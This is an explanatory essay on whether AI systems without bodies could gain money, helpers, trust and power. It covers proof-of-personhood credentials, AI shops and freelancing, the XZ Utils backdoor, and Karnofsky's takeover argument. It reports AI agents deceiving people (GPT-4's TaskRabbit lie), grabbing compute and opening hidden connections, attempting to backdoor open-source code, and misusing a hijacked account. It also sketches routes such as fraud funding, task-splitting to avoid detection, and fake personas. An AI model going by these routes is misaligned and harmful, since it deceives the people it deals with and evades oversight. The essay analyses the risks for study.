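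Suppose a woman goes to a government office to get a credential. A clerk checks that she is real and hasn't already had one, and the office puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When she joins the council's consultation website, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that would be the same if she tried to join again, so the website can refuse a second account. Another website would get a different code, so matching the two sites' records wouldn't reveal that they shared a user.

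Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. If they are right, an online agent would need the credentials of 200 real people to invent 200 residents. It could need fewer people if there were several issuers, because one person could get a credential from each.

World ID is the largest attempt to build something like this. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to check that they haven't signed up before. By the end of 2025, the company had verified fewer than 20 million people, at most about one in 400 worldwide, against a goal of a billion. A website that accepted only World ID would turn away nearly everyone, so for now websites that use it also need to accept other kinds of proof.

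Many people also object to letting a company scan their eyes, because they can't replace an iris after a leak the way they can a password. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered in Kenya. The company says that it doesn't keep the iris images and that its credentials don't reveal who someone is. Even if that is true, people may worry about how the system will be used once it is common. A government that can require a credential for voting in an online consultation can also require one for criticising the government, and a dissident would have to trust that the cryptography worked and that the authorities hadn't weakened it.

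Other people couldn't get a credential even if they wanted one. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so a scheme based on passports would exclude them. An iris scan doesn't require documents, but it would still exclude someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest Orb or whose eyes it can't read. Excluding real people often does the most harm on the websites that most need protection from fake crowds, such as public consultations.

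A credential also can't show who is using it. Its owner might let an AI write every post, which would still leave one account per person, but might also sell or lend the credential. In 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China could get World IDs from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for as little as $30. At that price, 200 credentials would cost $6,000, about 100 times as much as 200 phone verifications at $0.29 each.

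Many influence operations could afford that. But a phone seller can use the same SIM card for hundreds of accounts, while each person has only one credential to sell. If the council banned 200 bought credentials, the agent would have to find another 200 people. Issuers could discourage sales by letting owners cancel a credential and get a new one, since a buyer wouldn't know how long it would keep working. Adler and colleagues also hope that people will keep credentials they need for their own accounts. That may deter someone who uses a credential every day, but it would do little where almost no websites require one and $30 is several days' wages.

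## Where would the money come from, and who would do the physical work?

An AI without a body can use money to get most of what it lacks, including accounts, other people's labour and computing power.

Computing could be the biggest expense. An agent that runs on its developer's machines doesn't pay for them, but the developer can switch it off. A copy running without permission would have to rent or steal machines. A large model may need at least one server with eight AI chips, which would cost about $140,000 a year at an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip. Only an online agent could pay for this itself, so the evidence on earnings concerns online agents, or bots whose owners handled the money.

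### A gift of $50,000

Truth Terminal is a bot that posts jokes and musings on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist in rural New Zealand, created it, and it had only a few dozen followers at first, according to Helm's article about Ayrey in The Information. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started a conversation with the bot and sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. DL News reports that the bot had written that it could use money for a "CPU to call my own", among other things.

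That October somebody launched a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the currency to an anonymous developer, though some traders believed that the AI had created it. They say that its value reached $300 million. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the bot's public wallet at just over $500,000, or about 0.2 per cent of GOAT's total value. Even that would have been hard to spend in full, because selling a large holding of a joke currency pushes down its price. GOAT passed $1 billion in November 2024 and later lost more than 90 per cent of its value.

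Ayrey also had control throughout. He created the bitcoin wallet and read the bot's replies before posting them, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that he admitted the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. Andreessen described his gift as a research grant to both the bot and Ayrey, so it partly funded an artist's project.

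The case does show that an AI can attract money by being entertaining, without deceiving anyone. But it depended on one rich admirer and on the bot's novelty. A later bot asking for $50,000 would be less novel and less likely to find such an admirer.

### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The company Andon Labs built the system and restocked the shop. The AI was supposed to make a profit, but it lost money. According to Anthropic, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

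Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely ended the weeks of losses. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still had to approve its purchases, stack the shelves and sometimes get it out of trouble. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

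Andon Labs then tried a proper shop. In 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and premises in San Francisco that rented for $7,500 a month. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after about four months. Rent for that period was about $30,000, so if the loss includes rent, the shop would have lost money even without paying it. Andon's café in Stockholm, run by another agent, had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Much of the rest had gone on one-off setup costs, but the agent had also ordered 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

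Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon's founders didn't expect theirs to make a profit. An AI that needed income would also probably choose a business that doesn't pay rent or sell food. But these agents began with money, premises and a legal employer behind them, all of which an agent operating without permission would first have to get.

### Freelance work

Freelancing online needs much less capital. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. The projects include floor plans, animations and data analysis, and the median price was $200. Human reviewers compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

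When the index was new, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, a sixfold rise in less than a year. Whether an agent could live on this depends on what each attempt costs:

average profit per attempt = price × chance that the client accepts − cost of the attempt

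The table applies the first part of this to a $200 project.

| Model | Share of projects accepted | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 per cent | $13 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 per cent | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 per cent | $32 | $150 |

An agent that spent up to the limit would lose money with any of these models, but some attempts would cost much less than that. A sensible agent would also choose its jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that early successes were mostly in areas such as audio editing, logos and report writing. If an agent succeeded at half of the $200 jobs it tried in those areas and spent $50 on each attempt, it would make an average of $50 per attempt before fees. So the results don't rule out a profitable AI freelancer, but they suggest it would have to be selective about its jobs.

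The index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to win the work, clarify what the client wants, and get paid.

Some clients may pay for bad work if they don't look closely. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a mess. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI to judge the work, the AI accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers did. An AI freelancer might therefore do best with clients who use another AI to check its work.

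Clients can also buy the same models themselves, and someone who knows that an AI can design a logo has little reason to pay a stranger $200 to ask one. This already seems to be affecting Upwork, which said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of the year. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90 per cent in the first quarter, but paid 13 per cent less on average. Better models will be able to do more of the work on the index, but the price of that work may fall at the same time.

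### Trading and theft

Trading requires no clients, only some money to start with. In autumn 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six leading LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. Two made a profit, and the other four each lost between about 30 and 63 per cent of their money. The contest lasted less than three weeks, so luck could explain their ranking. But together they lost more than a quarter of the money, so the contest gives no reason to think that LLMs can reliably beat the market.

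An AI could also steal money, which wouldn't require it to undercut anyone's price. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic had agents look for flaws in simulated copies of 2,849 recently published smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Because the contracts were copies, nobody lost anything. The agents found two new flaws that would have let them steal $3,694. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, so the profit would have been about $200. Cheaper or better models could quickly increase that profit, though other people's agents would be looking for the same flaws.

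*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) contains the best-known forecast of how much AI agents operating without permission could earn. It found no decisive barrier to these agents paying for their own computing. It estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of business email compromise, fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or a boss.

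The arithmetic is reasonable. The FBI counted about $55 billion in losses from this fraud worldwide over the decade to the end of 2023, or $5.5 billion a year, and 5 per cent of that is $275 million. The FBI's total includes attempted thefts that failed, so fraudsters received less than that. The 5 per cent is also an assumption about how well the agents would compete, and METR gave no date for reaching it. Two years later, there is no well-documented public case of an AI running a fraud business for its own benefit. The Mythos 5 agent showed some of the necessary skills, but it never had to collect a payment. Fraudsters usually do that through other people's bank accounts, and the account holders want a share and sometimes disappear with the money.

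An AI can also steal computing power directly. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, without being told to do either. They saw this as a side effect of the training. Unlike everything else in this comparison, the incident suggests that an AI might start acquiring resources without a person choosing that goal. But the agent was using chips its developers already owned and could take back.

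### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Koreans already earn money much as an online agent would have to, by working remotely for foreign companies under false identities, mostly as programmers. In 2024 a United Nations panel reported an estimate that they earn $250 million to $600 million a year, most of which goes to their government.

A worker applies for a job under an American's identity, which is often stolen, and passes a video interview. The company then posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from China or Russia. To the company's security team, the new employee seems to be working from a house in Arizona. The wages go into an account that the helper or another accomplice can use, and are then sent overseas.

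One of these helpers, Christina Chapman, lived in Arizona. The US Justice Department says her operation involved 68 stolen identities and 309 American companies, and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators found more than 90 laptops at her home, many labelled with the company and identity they belonged to. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, about 1 per cent of what the scheme brought in. If she earned roughly that much, physical help was a small part of the scheme's cost.

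American police can also reach the helpers. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. That November it announced guilty pleas from five people who had helped workers get jobs at more than 136 companies. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years, but the accused were out of reach. Nobody could arrest an AI either, but police could arrest its helpers, as they did Chapman.

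AI already does some of this work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers who held jobs at large companies apparently couldn't write code or professional English without Claude. Claude may have done most of the work they were paid for, though people still chose the goal, appeared in the meetings and took the money.

In one important respect, the comparison overstates what an AI acting alone could do, because these workers have a state behind them. North Korea selects and trains them, shelters them from prosecution, and has spent decades building networks to move money past sanctions. A new agent would have none of this. However, each North Korean can do only a few jobs at once and has to sleep, while a capable agent could do hundreds. But the employees it posed as would all think and write alike, and each would need a laptop in somebody's house.

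### When AI text has moved people

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023, when OpenAI let outside researchers from a group now called METR test GPT-4 before its release. They wanted to see whether GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

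GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and a person operated the website and relayed the messages. GPT-4 was therefore closer to an answer-only system with a cooperative user than to an online agent. The test showed that a model would deceive someone to get a task done, which was useful to know in 2023, but it didn't show that GPT-4 could have found and paid the worker without help.

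Agents in the AI Village did more for themselves. The AI Village is a public project that gives several models their own computers, a shared chat and a goal. In 2025 the goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents wrote one, chose a park in San Francisco and invited people, and 23 came. They also wasted time on a list of 93 contacts they had made up, and they needed a human volunteer to run the event. Many of the guests probably came because AI agents had organised it, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI could attract a crowd while hiding what it was.

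The listing for a Halloween parade in Dublin attracted a much larger crowd with less effort. On 31 October 2024, people filled O'Connell Street to wait for a parade that a website had announced, until the police told them that none was coming. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* credits this to an LLM, but a person published the listing, on a site that made money from advertisements. The owner, who lived in Pakistan, said it was an honest mistake and that AI had only helped with the writing. People found the page through Google and shared it on social media. Nobody had to persuade them to do anything unusual, because they already wanted to see a Halloween parade and only needed a location.

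### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. An agent searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task, and pays when somebody has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the company's count. The tasks were small, such as checking that a shop exists or holding up a sign for a photograph. JURIST adds that the agents usually work for a company or developer, who presumably chose the goal.

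Signing up takes a few minutes and doesn't mean that anyone has done any work. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that early on, when the site claimed about 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One request to collect a parcel for $40 drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. *AI Agents Are Now Hiring Humans* reports that only 13 per cent of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid, and that the first completed job was preaching for an agent that called itself the prophet of a lobster-themed religion. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Some of these reports date from the site's first weeks, and business may have picked up since. A count of paid, finished jobs would be much more informative than the 776,000, but the company doesn't seem to have published one that anybody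 has checked.

Andon's shops are better evidence that an AI can hire people and keep them. Luna advertised on a jobs website, held interviews and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell them at first that their boss would be an AI. Andon's founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs is also the legal employer and guarantees the wages, as Fortune (2026) notes. So the staff had good reason to expect their pay, whatever Luna did. They might not have taken the same job from an anonymous agent with a cryptocurrency wallet.

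Luna was also bad at making sure that people did the work. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it, and dismissed the employee only after someone reminded it. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," another employee told the New York Times. An agent that relied on strangers for something important would need to check whether they had done it, but a photograph of a delivered parcel is easy to fake.

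### Splitting a job among people who don't know its purpose

An AI could look for people who would knowingly help it, as Karnofsky suggests, or it could divide a plan into errands so ordinary that nobody would ask what they were for. For example, one person could rent a storage unit, another could sign for a delivery, and a third could move a box.

North Korea has shown that people can be tricked into carrying out even an assassination. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died within the hour. Men had previously paid the women for several harmless pranks, and the women said they thought they were filming another one for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges against both of them.

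But the women did only the last few seconds of the work. Someone with training had made the nerve agent, and someone had brought it into Malaysia. North Korean suspects were at the airport that day and flew out soon afterwards. An AI could perhaps have recruited the women by message, but it would have needed other people to produce and handle the poison, and those people would have known what it was.

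Splitting a job also means involving more people, and each of them might talk:

chance that nobody raises the alarm = (1 − chance that one helper does)^number of helpers

Suppose, using invented figures, that one person doing all the work would have a 50 per cent chance of growing suspicious and calling the police. If the AI split the work among ten people, each with a 2 per cent chance, there would be an 82 per cent chance that nobody reported the plan. With 100 such people, that would fall to 13 per cent. These calculations assume that the helpers act independently, which they wouldn't if they heard the same rumour. Splitting the work therefore works well for a short plan with a few errands, but badly for anything that takes hundreds of people. Even if someone did call the police, the report might come too late or reach an officer who saw nothing wrong with an errand such as renting a storage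 unit.

Some work is hard to disguise even when an AI splits it into small tasks. A trained chemist can often work out the purpose of a process from the materials and precautions. Sellers of dangerous materials may have to check licences and keep records, so they may question an order that a courier would think innocent. A large building has neighbours, and usually an inspector, who might notice what is happening there. Someone also has to assemble the pieces, and that person will see more of the plan than anyone who supplied a part.

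One famous exception is Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where tens of thousands of people worked during the Second World War, most of them without knowing that they were enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. Some spent whole shifts watching dials and turning knobs without knowing what the machines did. So it's possible to hide the purpose of even a huge, highly technical project from most of its workers. But the scientists in charge knew, and the US government could fence off the site, read people's letters, and tell them in wartime not to ask questions. An unknown company would find it harder to stop people asking.

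## How far does the need for trust limit it?

A stranger needs very little trust to hire someone to move a box, but needs much more, and has to keep it, to approve a company's payments or control software that millions of people use.

Being believed once is different from having lasting authority. The fraudsters who deceived Arup's employee got nothing more once the employee checked with head office. Someone with lasting authority doesn't have to persuade people each time. Colleagues pay the invoices she approves because approving them is her job, and they rarely check. The persuasion and romance-scam trials were too short to show whether an AI could gain such authority.

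The attack on XZ Utils is a well-documented attempt to gain trust by deception. Nobody has shown that AI played any part, and people presumably chose the goal. But the attacker or attackers seem to have done everything online, with accounts and software tools, so an online agent would have the same means.

### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, but much other software relied on it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, used it.

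On 29 October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. Tan sent more, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022. In April someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's work was taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. On 19 May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

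The messages then got harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens told him to be "aware of your own limits" and suggested handing over part of the work. On 29 June Collin called Tan practically a co-maintainer. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a new version of the software.

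On 23 February 2024 Tan added a backdoor that would have let someone with a secret key run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Tan hid most of it in test files, which people don't expect to be readable in a compression project. The script that activated it was only in the packages Tan released, so a programmer who read the public source code wouldn't have found it. Being able to publish releases was enough for Tan to distribute the backdoor. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, notes that Tan never had access to the project's main website or its original code store.

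On 4 March the backdoor began causing errors for people using the new version on Red Hat's Linux. Tan published a false explanation and, within five days, a repaired backdoor. Then someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had earlier contributed code that the backdoor relied on, asked Debian to adopt the repaired version, and two more unknown accounts supported the request. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* quotes a Debian contributor who objected to making such a large change that way. One of the unknown accounts replied that fixing the errors mattered more than a policy debate. Debian adopted the new version on 27 March.

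The next day Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, warned Debian privately. He had noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The bad versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, and nobody is known to have used the backdoor. Tan had won over the person best placed to judge a contributor's character, but Freund could find the fault without knowing anything about Tan.

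### What the extra personas added

It isn't certain that Kumar and Ens were fake. Their email addresses don't seem to have appeared anywhere else, even in data breaches, and Cox thinks somebody probably created them to put pressure on Collin. Securelist points out that they and Tan made similar spelling mistakes, but also considers that Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others later manipulated, and that the complaints may have been a coincidence. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct links between the accounts.

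Even if the personas were fake, they may have mattered less than Tan's work. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Tan nearly three weeks before Kumar demanded a new maintainer. The personas probably hurried Collin by making it seem that users were losing patience.

A similar attempt failed when the would-be maintainer had done little work on the software. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* describes a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software. The emails came under different names but made similar requests for the foundation to appoint this person as a new maintainer. The foundation gave none of the senders access.

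### What AI would speed up

Only eight of Tan's changes were malicious, according to Przymus and Durieux. Most of Tan's other work was on documentation and translations, which LLMs can now do cheaply. They can also write complaints like Kumar's in seconds. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, argues in Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* that creating a convincing fake contributor no longer takes significant effort, while checking a contributor is as much work as ever. An AI might also avoid some of the attacker's mistakes, such as making Tan's malicious changes at hours when Tan didn't usually work.

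The waiting would be harder to shorten. About 14 months passed between Tan's first contribution and the first clear sign that Tan could change the code directly, and nearly 14 more passed before the backdoor. Some of the second wait may have been deliberate, because new versions of Red Hat's Linux and Debian were due in 2024. But Collin could get to know Tan only as fast as Collin himself worked, and a newcomer who sent two years' worth of changes in a week would have alarmed him. The Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours on its attempt, and a maintainer refused its proposed change, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

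An AI could make up for the slow pace by starting many attempts at once. If it joined 100 projects and had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of gaining control of each, it would gain control of five on average. If the attempts were independent, it would have a 99 per cent chance of gaining control of at least one. Each attempt would still take two years, though, and one exposed persona could lead people to the others. The AI would also have to remain in use for that long. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its app less than two years after releasing it, and a newer model might not share an older one's plans.

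Taking over a trusted person's account is much quicker than earning trust. In May 2026 a developer at Fedora, another version of Linux, discovered that an AI agent had been using a contributor's account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the agent reassigned bug reports, made up replies, and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer. The contributor said somebody had compromised his login details, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. This doesn't establish who ran the agent or chose its goal. Fedora then removed the account's privileges, so the agent lost the trust that came with them.

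### Checks that more text doesn't pass

Suppose an AI posing as a school's roofing company emails the bursar to say that the company has a new bank account. She could check by ringing the company on the number from last year's invoice. The AI can send more emails, but it doesn't control that phone, so it would have to talk her out of ringing or take over the company's phone line.

A person who calls to check an emailed request has to get the phone number from somewhere other than the email. In early 2026 hackers spent weeks deceiving a maintainer of Axios, software unrelated to the news site. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* (2026) attributes the attack to North Korea. The hackers copied a company's identity, set up a fake office chat, and staged a video call in which they got him to install malware disguised as an update. They then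 tampered with packages that people download more than 100 million times a week. The hackers controlled both the chat and the call, which seemed to support each other. Robinson advises developers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel that they already know.

Calling back confirms only that a message came from the person it names. Even if Collin had called Jia Tan every week, whoever was playing Jia Tan could have answered.

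Requiring two people to approve each change limits what even a trusted person can do alone. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that a second developer check each change where possible, including those from maintainers. If two reviewers judged separately and each had a one in five chance of missing a harmful change (another invented figure), both would miss it only one time in 25. But a reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has approved something may barely read it. A project also needs a second reviewer, and at XZ Utils the obvious choice was the attacker, Jia Tan.

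Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also suggest asking whether anyone has met a contributor at an event. An AI with no body would need a human intermediary who could discuss compression software in person, and the same person would have to come back the next year. This is much harder to arrange than a parcel delivery, but the check also shuts out honest people who can't travel.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rely partly on references. They sign their work with cryptographic keys. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key can join the project's official collection only if someone already in it signs the key. This creates a chain of signatures back to Linus Torvalds, who runs the project. The rules apply to familiar people too. Brown, in *Zack's Kernel News*, reports that Torvalds rejected changes from a known contributor because they carried the wrong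 key, even though he thought they looked fine.

People who vouch for someone can also pass on their own misplaced trust. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund's warning, Collin proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of the compression code in the kernel itself. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm. Collin trusted Tan, and his reputation would have helped Tan get into a far more important project.

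In an October 2026 conference talk, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed replacing the kernel's system, which they consider outdated and hard to expand, with one based on proof of personhood. Proof of personhood could have stopped Kumar and Ens if one person was playing both. It probably wouldn't have stopped Tan, because at least one real person was presumably behind that name.

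### Do people already filter out strangers?

Alexander argues in an early 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that ordinary habits protect people even without formal checks. He writes that large numbers of people already fake friendships with him to win his support, and that he can ignore almost all of them. He replies to people he knows, people with some connection to his community, and people who have said something interesting before. Many other people spend their time in online communities that work like villages, with jargon and standards that outsiders struggle to copy. He expects that if bots became a serious nuisance, platforms would demand payment or proof of humanity, and users would put up with it.

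He also expects fear of a backlash to put companies off. He says he would never buy Pepsi again if a friend he had talked to every day for a year turned out to be a bot promoting it. He gave a 95 per cent chance that fewer than 10 per cent of his readers would report in 2030 that someone they had been good friends with for over a month was a chatbot, or that they strongly suspected so. But such a survey would miss any bots that nobody had suspected.

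His argument fits the evidence on mass persuasion, where fewer than one in a hundred people who saw an advertisement for a political chatbot talked to it. It works much less well against a persona trying to join one particular community. XZ Utils had about ten active members in its chat channel, and Tan became one of the project's most useful contributors. Filters like Alexander's let in people who have been helpful or interesting for a long time, and a patient AI could be both. It would have to do useful work until it betrayed anyone, so the community would benefit, as Collin did. The threat of a backlash also does little when nobody knows who is responsible, as with XZ Utils, where there is still no company to boycott.

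Filters also keep out honest strangers, as Alexander admits. A woman he didn't know once messaged him on Facebook, and he was about to block her as spam when she mentioned that she read his blog. A chatbot can now say it reads his blog too, and he expected to block more people like her as chatbots improved.

Volunteer programmers already face this choice. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes AI agents flooding them with vague reports of security flaws. One response is Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that lets projects refuse contributions from anyone a trusted member hasn't backed (Willison, *Vouch*, 2026).

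Suppose 1,000 strangers offer to help a group of projects, and ten of them are attackers. A filter that rejects 90 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of honest people would stop nine attackers and turn away 198 honest people. One of those 198 might have become the second maintainer that a project needed. Collin was vulnerable partly because he had so little help, so a strict filter could leave more maintainers in his position.

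### Assistants that people already consult

An assistant that people already use doesn't have to get past these filters or pretend to be anyone, because its users choose to open it. By September 2026, ChatGPT had a stated 1.2 billion weekly users.

That figure measures use, so it counts someone who asked ChatGPT for a pancake recipe the same as someone who asked whether to leave her husband. It doesn't measure whether either of them followed the advice.

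Attachment is much rarer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, it said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, since users who didn't pay couldn't choose it. The protests may have kept the model available for another six months.

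*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI that set out to win supporters might do better than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's admirers were asking for something they enjoyed, and they only had to complain or pay for a subscription. A model might lose many of its admirers if it asked for their savings.

Obedience would mean doing what an assistant says even when it harms them or seems wrong. The lawsuits allege that some vulnerable users did this, but they don't show how common it is. Most people who take an assistant's advice are doing something they already wanted to do. A driver who follows a satnav down an unfamiliar street will usually stop at the edge of a lake, though a few have driven in. Researchers could measure obedience by having an assistant recommend steadily worse options to volunteers and recording when they stop following it.

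Organisations can also give an AI authority directly. Luna could spend money and hire staff from the start because its owners wanted it to, while Jia Tan needed over a year to get control of a hobby project.

An assistant could also do harm without anyone obeying it or giving it formal powers, because people use it to check other things. The bursar might paste the roofing company's email into ChatGPT and ask whether it looks genuine, much as Demir asked Claude about the Mythos 5 agent's code. People who work this way rely on the assistant for the kind of check they could make by ringing a known number. If two managers who must both approve a payment ask the same assistant about it, they may both repeat its mistake.

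There seems to be no well-documented case of a widely used assistant deliberately giving false answers to help a fraud or an attack. An answer-only assistant would have less freedom than Jia Tan, because it can't choose who consults it and often never learns what they did next. Its developer can test it with fake invoices and replace it. It would soon be caught if it lied about every invoice. Lying about only one in a million would be much harder to detect, but the assistant would have to recognise the right invoice when it arrived, without knowing whether it came from a real bursar or a test.

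## Could an AI without a body defeat or kill humanity?

An assistant that lied about one invoice in a million could badly hurt a school or a company. Some people who study AI risk go much further and claim that AIs without bodies could overpower all of humanity or even kill everyone. Nobody can test this in a trial, so both sides rely mostly on argument, and the evidence bears on only some of the steps in those arguments.

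### Karnofsky's argument, premise by premise

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in detail that AIs could defeat humanity. By "defeat", he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether those AIs could succeed. His argument therefore concerns online agents that share a hostile aim, which no person gave them.

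Karnofsky first assumes that each AI can do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer. Bostrom had imagined AIs far cleverer than us, and Karnofsky wanted to show that the danger doesn't depend on that. Today's agents are not yet as capable as Karnofsky assumes. The best one in the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on about one in six freelance projects.

His second premise is about numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the machines to run a great many copies:

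copies that could run for a year = calculations used in training ÷ calculations one copy needs in a year

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that each copy needs 10^14 a second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run on less computing, which might raise their number into the billions.

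These figures are very rough and assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would be 3 million copies to start with rather than 300 million. A large population would also be hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, does about 10^15 calculations a second, so 300 million copies would need about 30 million of them. Each chip uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling, so together they would use about as much electricity as Britain does on average. Later chips will presumably need much less power, but the copies would still run mostly in huge buildings whose owners know where they are.

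The third premise is that the AIs could coordinate. Karnofsky compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. He expects a few AIs to cause trouble early and the rest to behave well, so that people go on building more of them. The AIs could easily contact each other by opening email accounts. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face managed something similar without anyone arranging it, but people had given them a common task.

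Fourth, the AIs need money and human allies. Karnofsky expects them to earn money from research and trading, and to recruit people through deception, threats, or honest promises to treat them well after a takeover. AI agents have earned little so far, and the ones that kept human staff had a company's support.

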